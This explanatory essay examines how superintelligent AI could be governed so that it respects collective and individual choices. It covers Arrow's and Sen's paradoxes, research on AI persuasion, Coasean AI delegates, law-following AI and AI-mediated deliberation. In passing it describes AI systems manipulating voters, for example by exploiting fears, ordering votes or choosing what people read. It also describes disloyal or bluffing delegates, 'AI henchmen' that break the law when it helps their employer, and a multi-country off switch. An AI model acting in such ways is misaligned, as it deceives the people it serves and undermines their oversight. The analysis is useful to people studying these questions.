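The White House accord covers development as well as release, but it is voluntary. Six companies signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal means of enforcing it. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

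An auditor hired by the company may hesitate to tell it to stop. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards. Shareholders can replace a board, but they aren't the public. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds most of the votes.

The Illinois law makes audits a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise. But an audit only produces a report, so it gives the public control only if a regulator, a court or the legislature can act on the findings. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies and can compel documents and testimony. It is investigating whether the companies used unfair or deceptive practices, which is a much narrower question than whether a system is safe.

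Embedded evaluators see more than most auditors because they work inside the company. Anthropic promised in September to admit some, and OpenAI said it would do the same. If evaluators found a dangerous system, they could warn the company, but the company would still decide what to do about it and how much to tell voters. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence.

The agreements between the United States and China give no one the power to inspect or stop anything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would respond on each side. In November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain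 under human control while Trump rejected global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump later said that they both favoured minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions", as reported in Romanian in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

The most specific result was an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could reduce the risk of an accidental war. But a single commander with an army of obedient machines would meet the requirement, so it would protect the public from its own rulers only if the humans involved included people who could refuse an unlawful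 order.

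## Can collective control leave individual choices intact?

A lawful order can be oppressive too. If the region's residents fully controlled their energy system, 60% of them could vote to have it cut the electricity to every bedroom at 10 p.m. because they think people should sleep more. Nobody would have seized control and the system would have followed its instructions, but the other 40% would lose electricity in their bedrooms without having agreed to it.

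Michael Dickens raises this objection in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, an August 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI). He thinks ASI would by default end liberal democracy even if developers solved alignment, and that people would keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled the systems let them. He doesn't think it would be enough to put a democratic government in control or to let people vote on what the system does. He uses the writer Andy Masley's phrase "homogenizing democracy" for an arrangement that makes everyone do what the majority wants.

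Suppose the region votes on 20 private matters, such as bedtimes, diets and dress. A 60% majority wins each vote, and people's opinions on one matter are unrelated to their opinions on the others. The average resident is then outvoted on eight of them. Only about 73 of the two million residents get their way on everything, whereas all two million would if people decided these matters for themselves.

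Majorities already have the legal power to restrict individual choices, but enforcing the restrictions is expensive. When the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years, according to estimates by the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel. Federal agents couldn't watch every home, but a system that ran people's homes could. Minorities would then lose any freedom they have only because rules against them are expensive to enforce.

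Dickens would rather pause AI development, but he sketches a fallback in which developers give everyone a personal AI assistant, improve it slightly, share the improved version and repeat. Each improvement would have to be small enough that the new systems couldn't defeat all the older ones combined, so a developer who withheld the latest version would gain little. He gives this perhaps a 1–10% chance of working, partly because it needs slow progress and an enforceable treaty, just as a pause would. The plan also wouldn't protect animals, which can't use an assistant to assert their interests.

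Most democracies protect minorities with rights that an ordinary majority can't override. The region could do the same by forbidding its system to control bedroom lights. But someone has to decide which matters are private, and even a very clever system can't always both respect private choices and follow the wishes everyone shares.

### No perfect way to add up preferences

A superintelligent system might find a fairer way to combine people's preferences than majority voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to how good any such method can be. His conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains them, are that a method should

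- always rank the options from best to worst, without going round in a circle
- work whatever preferences people have
- rank one option above another if everybody does
- not simply copy one person's preferences
- compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two

With three or more options, no method can meet all five conditions.

Majority voting can fail the first. Suppose the region has three equal groups of voters. Group A prefers nuclear to wind to solar, group B prefers wind to solar to nuclear, and group C prefers solar to nuclear to wind. Two-thirds of voters then prefer nuclear to wind, two-thirds prefer wind to solar, and two-thirds prefer solar to nuclear. If they vote on wind and solar first, wind wins that vote and then loses to nuclear. If they start with nuclear and wind, nuclear wins and then loses to solar. If they start with nuclear and solar, solar wins and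 then loses to wind. A system that chose the order of the votes could therefore get any of the three results without influencing any voter.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests going beyond them, either by collecting information about how strongly people feel or by bringing in standards from outside their preferences. In the energy vote, each group could score the options from 0 to 10:

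| | Nuclear | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group C | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 12 |

Wind wins, although group C likes it least. If group C pretends to value nuclear at 10, nuclear wins with 20, and the group gains by lying. A superintelligent system might detect the lie by predicting how people really feel. The result would then depend on its prediction instead of what voters said, and somebody would still have to decide whether one person's 10 should count as much as another's.

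*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes a less ambitious aim, under which AI systems would count as misaligned only if they acted against clearly established social preferences, such as basic human rights. This seems sensible for ruling out the worst outcomes, but it doesn't help the region choose between reactors and wind farms. Even a right that everyone accepts can also conflict with something else that everyone wants.

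### Prude, Lewd and the book

The economist Amartya Sen found such a conflict between two people. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most people would rather see white ones. "Paretian" refers to the principle, named after Vilfredo Pareto, that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

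In Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which at most one of them will read. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would prefer the thought of Prude having to read it.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd | Lewd wants to read it, and it's his own reading |
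| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st | Prude doesn't want to read it, and it's his own reading |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd | Both would prefer Prude to read it |

If Prude isn't reading, whether Lewd reads is up to Lewd, so "Lewd reads" should rank above "nobody reads". If Lewd isn't reading, whether Prude reads is up to Prude, so "nobody reads" should rank above "Prude reads". And since both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", society should too. The ranking is circular, so any outcome a system chooses violates one of the two principles.

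A more intelligent system couldn't find a right answer here, because no outcome satisfies both principles. The circle requires unusual preferences. Without ties, two people can rank three outcomes in 36 combinations, and only two produce a circle. But a region of two million people contains about two trillion pairs. If one pair in a million had a conflict like this, there would be two million such conflicts.

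*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's result to the people whose ratings developers use to train language models. It notes that Sen makes weaker assumptions about rankings than Arrow, requiring only that some option comes out best. In the paper's example, two raters disagree about whether a model should say that a political party is fascist, say that it isn't, or say that the matter is complicated. However, no rater has an obvious personal right to decide what a chatbot tells the public about a party, so Sen's paradox seems more relevant to systems that run people's homes.

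### Ways out of the paradox

Prude and Lewd could make a deal. Without one, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's telling, which *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, they agree that only Prude will read it, a result that Sen considers illiberal. If both agree freely, it is hard to see what's illiberal about making the deal. Enforcing it is more of a problem. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude gets his favourite outcome by not reading it either, so somebody has to check that he reads it.

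A superintelligent system could search two trillion pairs for deals that suit both sides, and monitor those deals with few resources. But enforcing the deal here would mean watching a man in his own home to make him read a book he hates. Such deals also reward people for planning to do things that offend others. Someone with no interest in the book could threaten to read it in the hope that Prude would pay him not to.

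Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. If Prude's and Lewd's opinions of each other's reading don't count, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the conflict disappears. But it's hard to decide which preferences to ignore. The resident who objects to the power line may dislike its hum, its effect on the price of her house, or just knowing that it's there. A better system could measure the hum and predict the price, but it couldn't determine by measurement whether her dislike of seeing pylons should count.

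Society could limit the rights instead. In a 1974 version by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a person gives up a right when using it would lead others to make choices that leave that person worse off. Prude could insist on not reading the book, but Lewd would then read it, which Prude likes even less. So Prude gives up his right and reads it. A superintelligent system could also help here by foreseeing long chains of consequences. But if it decided for Prude that he had given up his right, it would be replacing his present choice with a predicted one.

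The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed treating rights as limits on what others may do, with no role in ranking outcomes. Lewd may then read the book without anyone asking whether society prefers that he does, and the system may not take it away. Society ranks only the outcomes that remain after people have used their rights. This gives up the principle that society should follow every unanimous preference, which seems a small loss if that principle would make Prude read.

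It's also the easiest solution to write into a system's constitutional limits. But the limits have to cover influence as well as force. A system forbidden to take Lewd's book could still recommend a better one, schedule his favourite programme for the evening, or persuade him that reading is bad for his eyes. A more intelligent system is better at enforcing limits on people, but its own limits are harder to enforce.

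Redefining freedom doesn't remove the paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does. Dickens's complaint that liberties would depend on the controllers' permission is close to this view. List (2004) shows in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this kind of freedom leads to a version of the same conflict. Mapping Ignorance describes a more recent proof by Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even if the theory allows people to understand the same events differently.

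### What abundance can't buy

Growth would settle many ordinary disputes. Residents now have to pay 20% more for electricity to save the hill. If everyone's income rose tenfold and the extra cost stayed the same, it would feel like a 2% increase does today, and they would probably bury the cable.

But some things stay scarce however much an economy produces. If 1,000 houses overlook the hill and everyone's income rises tenfold, people can bid ten times as much for them, but still only 1,000 households get the view. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in the 1970s. Status is the purest example, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of respondents said they would rather earn more than the people around them, even if it halved their real income. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers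 are weak evidence of what people would really give up.

A superintelligent system could reduce these conflicts a little by designing beautiful virtual landscapes, or by helping people find small communities where each of them is admired for something. That would suit people who want a beautiful view or some admiration, but not someone who wants the valley where her grandparents lived or the respect of a particular rival.

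Disputes about children are even harder to settle. If one parent wants a religious upbringing and the other doesn't, being able to afford any school won't resolve the disagreement, because the child grows up only once. The child also has interests that both parents might represent poorly. New technology could bring more people into these disputes. If parents could choose a child's temperament, for example, their neighbours might want to forbid it.

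Prude's objection to Lewd's reading doesn't depend on scarcity either, and free books would give him more readers to object to. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people respecting one another's personal choices. The paradox would disappear if Prude stopped caring what Lewd read, and a persuasive enough system might change his mind through conversation alone.

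### How persuasive AI already is

AI systems are already better at changing minds in writing than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and used neutral chats about something else as a comparison.

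| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

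The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

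These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading offers some reassurance about lasting control of opinion, but not about a well-timed campaign. Talking to all two million residents for 14 minutes each would take about 470,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 300 canvassers. An AI system with enough hardware could do it the evening before a referendum. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

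The participants were also paid for their attention, and they were talking to strangers. Friends or trusted local figures might compete better with AI than debating champions did. The experiments used present-day models, so they don't set an upper limit on how persuasive a superintelligent system could be.

### Telling help from manipulation

People would sometimes want a superintelligent system to change their minds. If the resident opposes the power line because she wrongly believes it would make her ill, the system helps her by correcting that belief. But if the system is trying to get the line built and exploits her fear of blackouts to win her support, most people would call that manipulation, even if every blackout it mentions really happened.

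Her own impression wouldn't settle which it was. In the persuasion experiments, participants were almost equally likely to feel their partner had lied whether few or many of the claims were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Asking residents afterwards whether they felt manipulated would therefore reveal very little about whether they had been.

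A more promising test is whether a system can persuade people either way. The region could divide its residents at random and have the system argue for reactors to one half and for wind to the other. Suppose 70% of the first group then favour reactors, compared with 40% of the second. If arguments never backfire, the system can move about 30% of people to whichever side it argues for. The side it took could therefore decide a close referendum. That wouldn't prove manipulation, since people who know little about reactors ought to be open to argument.

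Giving both sides equally good AI advocates would help in a debate over reactors and wind, but someone still has to choose which positions get an advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence simply by deciding what their models will argue for.

The problem is worse when a system's aim is to satisfy people. Suppose burying the cable costs $50 million, and persuading residents to like pylons costs $50,000. If the system judges itself by how content people are at the end, it will favor persuasion because it is cheaper. If it judges itself by what they wanted at the start, it has no reason to persuade them, but it also ignores anyone who has genuinely changed their mind. Letting residents approve in advance how the system may influence them avoids both faults, but they would have to foresee how that influence would change them.

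### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are neither a full account of what people value nor a suitable standard for how AI systems should behave. Their criticism applies to Russell's proposal that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences.

They begin with how machines learn what people want. A common model assumes that a person chooses option c with probability

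P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the value she expects from the option and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. Suppose the resident chooses the buried cable over the power line in 73% of surveys. With two options, this means that β times the difference in value is about 1. She could care a little about the cable and choose carefully (a difference of 1 and β = 1), or care a great deal and choose carelessly (10 and 0.1). The figures even fit a person who prefers the power line and tends to choose the opposite of what she wants (−1 and −1). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such absurd ones. The system therefore has to assume something about human error before it can learn anything about human wishes.

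They also doubt that people always have a fixed preference to discover. The resident may not value the hill at any particular amount of money until somebody asks her, and may then work out a figure from whatever reasons occur to her. She may reach a different figure if she later thinks of other reasons, or answers as a mother instead of a bill-payer, and a single number for each option doesn't show this variation.

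They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role negotiate its standards. Society would have many systems with different duties, and none would try to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. The region's system might have the duties of a good grid operator: keep the power on, publish honest costs and stay out of referendums. It wouldn't need to know how much each resident loves the hill. A personal assistant would have other duties, such as helping her write her objection.

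This fits well with treating rights as limits on action, and it removes the incentive to make people easier to please. But residents would still have to agree on the standards, so Arrow's problem returns when they vote. The problem may be milder for standards, because people who disagree about reactors can still agree that the grid operator shouldn't campaign. A role can also be unjust, and a system that performed it faithfully would continue the injustice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a research agenda and don't claim to have settled the matter.

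### Deciding without having to compete

Paul Christiano worries that people may never get a fair chance to work out what they want, because competition pushes them towards whatever beliefs and ways of life help them win. He would like to separate competition from deliberation. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would each have an aligned AI system that earned money for them and kept them safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob could think, argue and change at their own pace, then tell their systems how to use what they had gained. Unlike a truce, this wouldn't require anyone to stop competing.

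One objection is that competition also corrects mistakes. A firm with foolish ideas loses money, but a person whose AI system earns her living can keep her foolish ideas indefinitely. In a discussion of the proposal, another researcher, Wei Dai, worried that societies drift into worse ways of thinking when they don't suffer for it, and guessed that bad deliberation could lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Neither had data. Christiano mainly feared that people would use AI to lock in a bad view before they had time to reconsider, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

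Deliberation also takes time that a fast economy might not allow. Christiano imagined it lasting ten years or perhaps a generation, though he admitted this might be unrealistic. Alice can let her AI system manage her money for that long, but she can't leave it to raise her children. If the region floods the valley in the second year, she will reach her conclusions about the valley too late.

Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is the hardest part to separate. People need to hear from others to think well, but the same conversations give rivals a chance to manipulate them. Alice's system could protect her from Bob's persuaders only by deciding which messages reach her. It would then have the same power over her opinions that the region's system had over voters when it wrote their briefing papers.

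## What arrangements have been proposed to respect individual preferences?

Christiano's plan doesn't cover what should happen when smoke from Bob's factory drifts over Alice's garden. Other writers have proposed ways to settle such conflicts, but they disagree about whether the final decision should rest with the two neighbours, the law, the owners of the AI systems, a public assembly or the systems themselves. Alice could also move away. Nobody has tried any of these arrangements with a superintelligent system, though researchers have tested parts of a few with current models.

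### Bargaining between AI delegates

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier would leave the decision to the neighbours. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He wants everyone to have an AI delegate to represent their interests in bargaining, markets and politics. The idea builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle conflicts over pollution privately if bargaining were cheap.

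Suppose a factory is worth 100 to its owner and harms each of ten neighbours by 8. The total harm is 80, so there are prices at which everyone would agree to let it run. Who pays depends on who holds the right:

| | Neighbours have a right to clean air | Owner has a right to pollute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the factory run? | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | Owner pays neighbours 80 to 100 | None |
| Owner's gain | 0 to 20 | 100 |
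| Neighbours' total gain | 0 to 20 | −80 |

If the harm were 12 each, or 120 in total, the factory would close under either rule. Neighbours with a right to clean air would refuse anything the owner could afford to offer, and neighbours without one would pay the owner between 100 and 120 to stop. So when bargaining is easy, the law determines who pays but not whether the factory runs. Krier acknowledges that this can fail if people are poor. Someone who would want 12 to put up with the smoke may have only 3 to spend on stopping it.

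Today, the cost of negotiating often prevents such deals. If lawyers charge 3 for each of the ten neighbours, their total bill of 30 exceeds the possible gain of 20. Delegates might negotiate for almost nothing. A delivery firm's system could pay a small fee to use a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route if that were cheaper. Cheaper negotiation could speed up growth, because worthwhile projects wouldn't have to wait for officials to study them.

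But making negotiation easier doesn't stop people from bluffing. If one neighbour demands 29 and the others ask for 8, the total is 101 and the deal collapses. Krier suggests that neighbours form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment she would accept. Software adds these up and makes the owner a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says members would have no reason to exaggerate, but this depends on how the club shares the money. If it shares equally, a neighbour who enters 18 instead of 8 raises the total to 90 and her own payment from 8 to 9. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when each member has a veto and only that member knows her own minimum, the chance of completing a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows, whatever the bargaining rules. Better delegates wouldn't solve this, since a loyal delegate would bluff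 on behalf of the person it represents.

Krier's other remedy is to charge people a regular percentage of the price they name. At 5% a year, a neighbour who names 8 pays 0.40 and one who names 29 pays 1.45. This discourages bluffing, but an honest person who names a high price pays just as much as a bluffer who names the same one. In the energy example, the resident who loves the hill would have to pay more than her neighbours every year because she values it more.

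Her protection also depends on whether she has the right at all, which Krier calls a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law, let democratic politics change it, and give people equal votes on matters such as a neighbourhood's character. Voters would therefore settle much of the hardest question, who holds which rights, before any bargaining began. He also wants governments to subsidise delegates for people on low incomes.

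Andrei and Garlappi (2025) point out in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that bargaining also works badly when people disagree about the harm. They propose payments that depend partly on outcomes everyone can observe later. Such payments might work for smoke, but the owner of a reactor may be unable to pay for a disaster after it happens. Krier accepts that some dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, have no price, and leaves those to the state.

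A reader of his essay raises a different objection, that some of the effort of making deals is useful. Writing a letter of objection takes an evening, so an official who receives one knows the writer cares. If delegates object to everything automatically, she learns much less from the letters.

The delegates must also be loyal. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, predicts that firms will design agents and make money from them, which gives firms a reason to favour their own products. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal delegates, but customers would first have to notice the disloyalty. Even loyal delegates could cause problems as a group. A paper by Krier and others, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), argues that safety research has focused on single systems and far less on groups of them.

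Most work on the proposal is at an early stage. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on delegates that negotiate and check agreements for people. The economist Alex Imas has tested whether AI agents can barter when each starts with one good and is trying to get another, but the test did not affect any real person's air or land.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

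*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents serve their employers but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their employer, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

Present-day models can already read laws with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect programmers to translate statutes into code. An agent could look up a new statute, or consult a lawyer in a hard case. It could take some legal risks and would not have to follow every minor rule perfectly. They care most about core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government. A ministry might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

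In the example of the 20 officers, replacing 15 of them with obedient machines raised the chance that an unlawful order would succeed from about 1% to 33%. Suppose instead that the machines refuse orders they identify as unlawful, but all run the same model, which has a 5% chance of mistaking this order for a lawful one. The order then succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If machines replace all 20 officers, it succeeds 5% of the time, because a single mistake by the shared model is enough. Keeping a few human officers, or using models that don't share their mistakes, would reduce this risk.

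If a superintelligent system follows the law, voters influence it through the laws they or their representatives pass, and only legal rights protect a dissenter. The system would carry out a vote to cut off bedroom electricity at 10 p.m. unless a constitutional right prevented this. Even with such a right, the system would have to interpret it, for example by deciding what counts as an unreasonable intrusion into someone's home. A persuasive system might also obey the law while campaigning to change it.

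Having agents follow the law would probably slow growth only a little, since firms are supposed to obey it anyway. But legislators write some laws expecting patchy enforcement. If builders ignore a tenth of the planning rules, agents that follow all of them will build more slowly until someone repeals the pointless ones.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that the law currently imposes duties on persons, so AI systems have no legal duties of their own to follow. It proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines this proposal and looks for analogues in other legal systems, including Spain's. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Some AI companies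 already instruct their agents to follow the law, but the full legal scheme remains a proposal.

### Leaving instead of voting

People who disagree could also live under different rules. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that no single community could be best for everyone, because people differ too much. He proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people form communities with whatever rules they like, including strict ones, and anyone may leave. A central authority would protect the right to leave and stop communities from attacking each other.

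Separate districts would easily settle the bedtime dispute. The 60% who want the lights out at 10 p.m. could live in one district and the other 40% in another, and nobody would be outvoted. This becomes harder when people disagree about many things. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of answers, so a region of two million people might need a district for every two residents to give everyone exactly the rules they want. Eight districts could cover every combination of answers to only three questions.

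A right to leave protects a dissenter only if she has somewhere to go and can afford the move. According to the United Nations, about 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. In Gallup surveys, about 16% of adults say they would like to move to another country permanently. The surveys measure wishes, not plans, but they suggest that many people can't easily use a right to leave. Economic growth could reduce moving costs, but it would not help a resident who wants to stay in the valley where her grandparents lived.

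Children are a further problem, because they don't choose the community they grow up in. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should also have considered what the children wanted. The right to leave may mean little in practice to a child who has learned only one way of life.

Districts could try different approaches to growth and copy whatever worked. They could also compete by skipping safety checks. If one district built a dangerous superintelligent system, moving to another wouldn't protect anyone. The central authority would therefore have to be strong enough to stop the most reckless district, and people would have to control that authority too. Federal states and migration provide some evidence about leaving, but none about an enforcer with that much power.

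### Buying a share in the developers

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, while a host government, probably the United States, regulates the companies. Foreign investors would have a stake in the companies' success and perhaps less reason to race against them.

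Bostrom draws a comparison with a project owned by the US government. Even if every American had an equal share in it, 95.8% of the world's people would have none. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything, that distribution scores about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92, although the richest 1% still own almost half of all wealth.

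Votes could be more concentrated than profits. Bostrom describes three classes of stock, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He chose the numbers only for illustration and would like votes to be widely distributed. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes, so most investors would earn money from their shares but have little say.

Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote against it or sell their shares, but people too poor to buy shares have to rely on a government, charity or public fund. Bostrom replies that poor people would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives. Taxes on the company could also pay for services that reach them.

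The proposal wouldn't slow growth by itself, and cheap capital might speed it up. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. A single company with a large lead could pause to make its systems safer, but competing companies might not dare to.

This arrangement could break down if the host government seized the company once it became valuable enough. Bostrom suggests spreading the data centres across several countries and requiring regular signed messages from those countries to keep them running. With ten countries and seven required messages, any four countries could stop the data centres by withholding theirs. He intends this to protect investors, but it would also be an off switch that no single country controlled.

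Bostrom intends the arrangement mainly for the period before full superintelligence. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, he calls it "basically the status quo" and says he is proposing it without great conviction. Anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in some AI developers, but the stronger protections for investors remain a proposal.

### Letting a machine draft the compromise

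Owners could also ask the public what to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help people with different views find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

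1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. A simulated election, in which everyone's predicted ranking counted equally, chose which ones to show.
3. The participants ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine revised the statement, and the participants voted again.

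Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and had a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced negotiator.

People's views also moved closer together. In the main experiments, the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a proposition and the share that disagreed widened by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change when people only read each other's opinions. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

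Dissenters had more influence on the revised statement than their numbers would suggest. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. But opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Dissenters also had no veto, so their protection was limited to influencing the wording.

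Tessler and colleagues repeated the process with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. Even so, that change in support would reverse a referendum result, so anyone who could secretly adjust such a mediator would have considerable power.

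The process takes each participant about 15 minutes per question. If all two million residents of the region took part, one question would take 500,000 hours, while a random sample of 200 would need 50. Deliberation needn't slow growth much if officials save it for important goals and use samples, but most residents would then have no direct say.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests including everyone by having groups of ten each agree on a statement, then combining the statements ten at a time over successive rounds. Two million people would need seven rounds. Minority views could disappear as statements are combined. Suppose 10% of people share a concern, and a statement includes it only if at least three of its ten sources do. About 7% of first-round statements would include the concern, then 3% of second-round statements, and almost none after that. This rule is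 hypothetical, and the Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight than it does, but nobody has yet shown that the machine would keep doing so through seven rounds.

Critics also question the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that this aim may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't say deliberation should have it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, which are hard to build when participants never speak to one another. In a study of 1,850 Germans described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants were less willing to join AI-facilitated deliberation, although they didn't see what such a system produces.

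AI delegates could save people time by deliberating for them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put this into practice on a public website where each agent interviewed its user and then joined debates in the user's absence. When the paper appeared, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't, but the results suggest that delegates' opinions partly reflect the model's own habits. This is also a problem for Krier's proposal, because a delegate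 that lacks accurate information about its owner's preferences can't bargain well for her.

### Constitutions that the public writes

Public opinion could also shape how AI systems behave in general. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. In one project involving Anthropic, members of the public suggested and voted on the principles. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes the sample as about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography. The project produced a 75-clause constitution.

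A model that researchers trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the publicly trained model performed at least as well overall, but points out that the process was a kind of majority rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process gave no formal guarantee of fairness, and suggests treating the choice of the constitution's clauses as an election with several winners.

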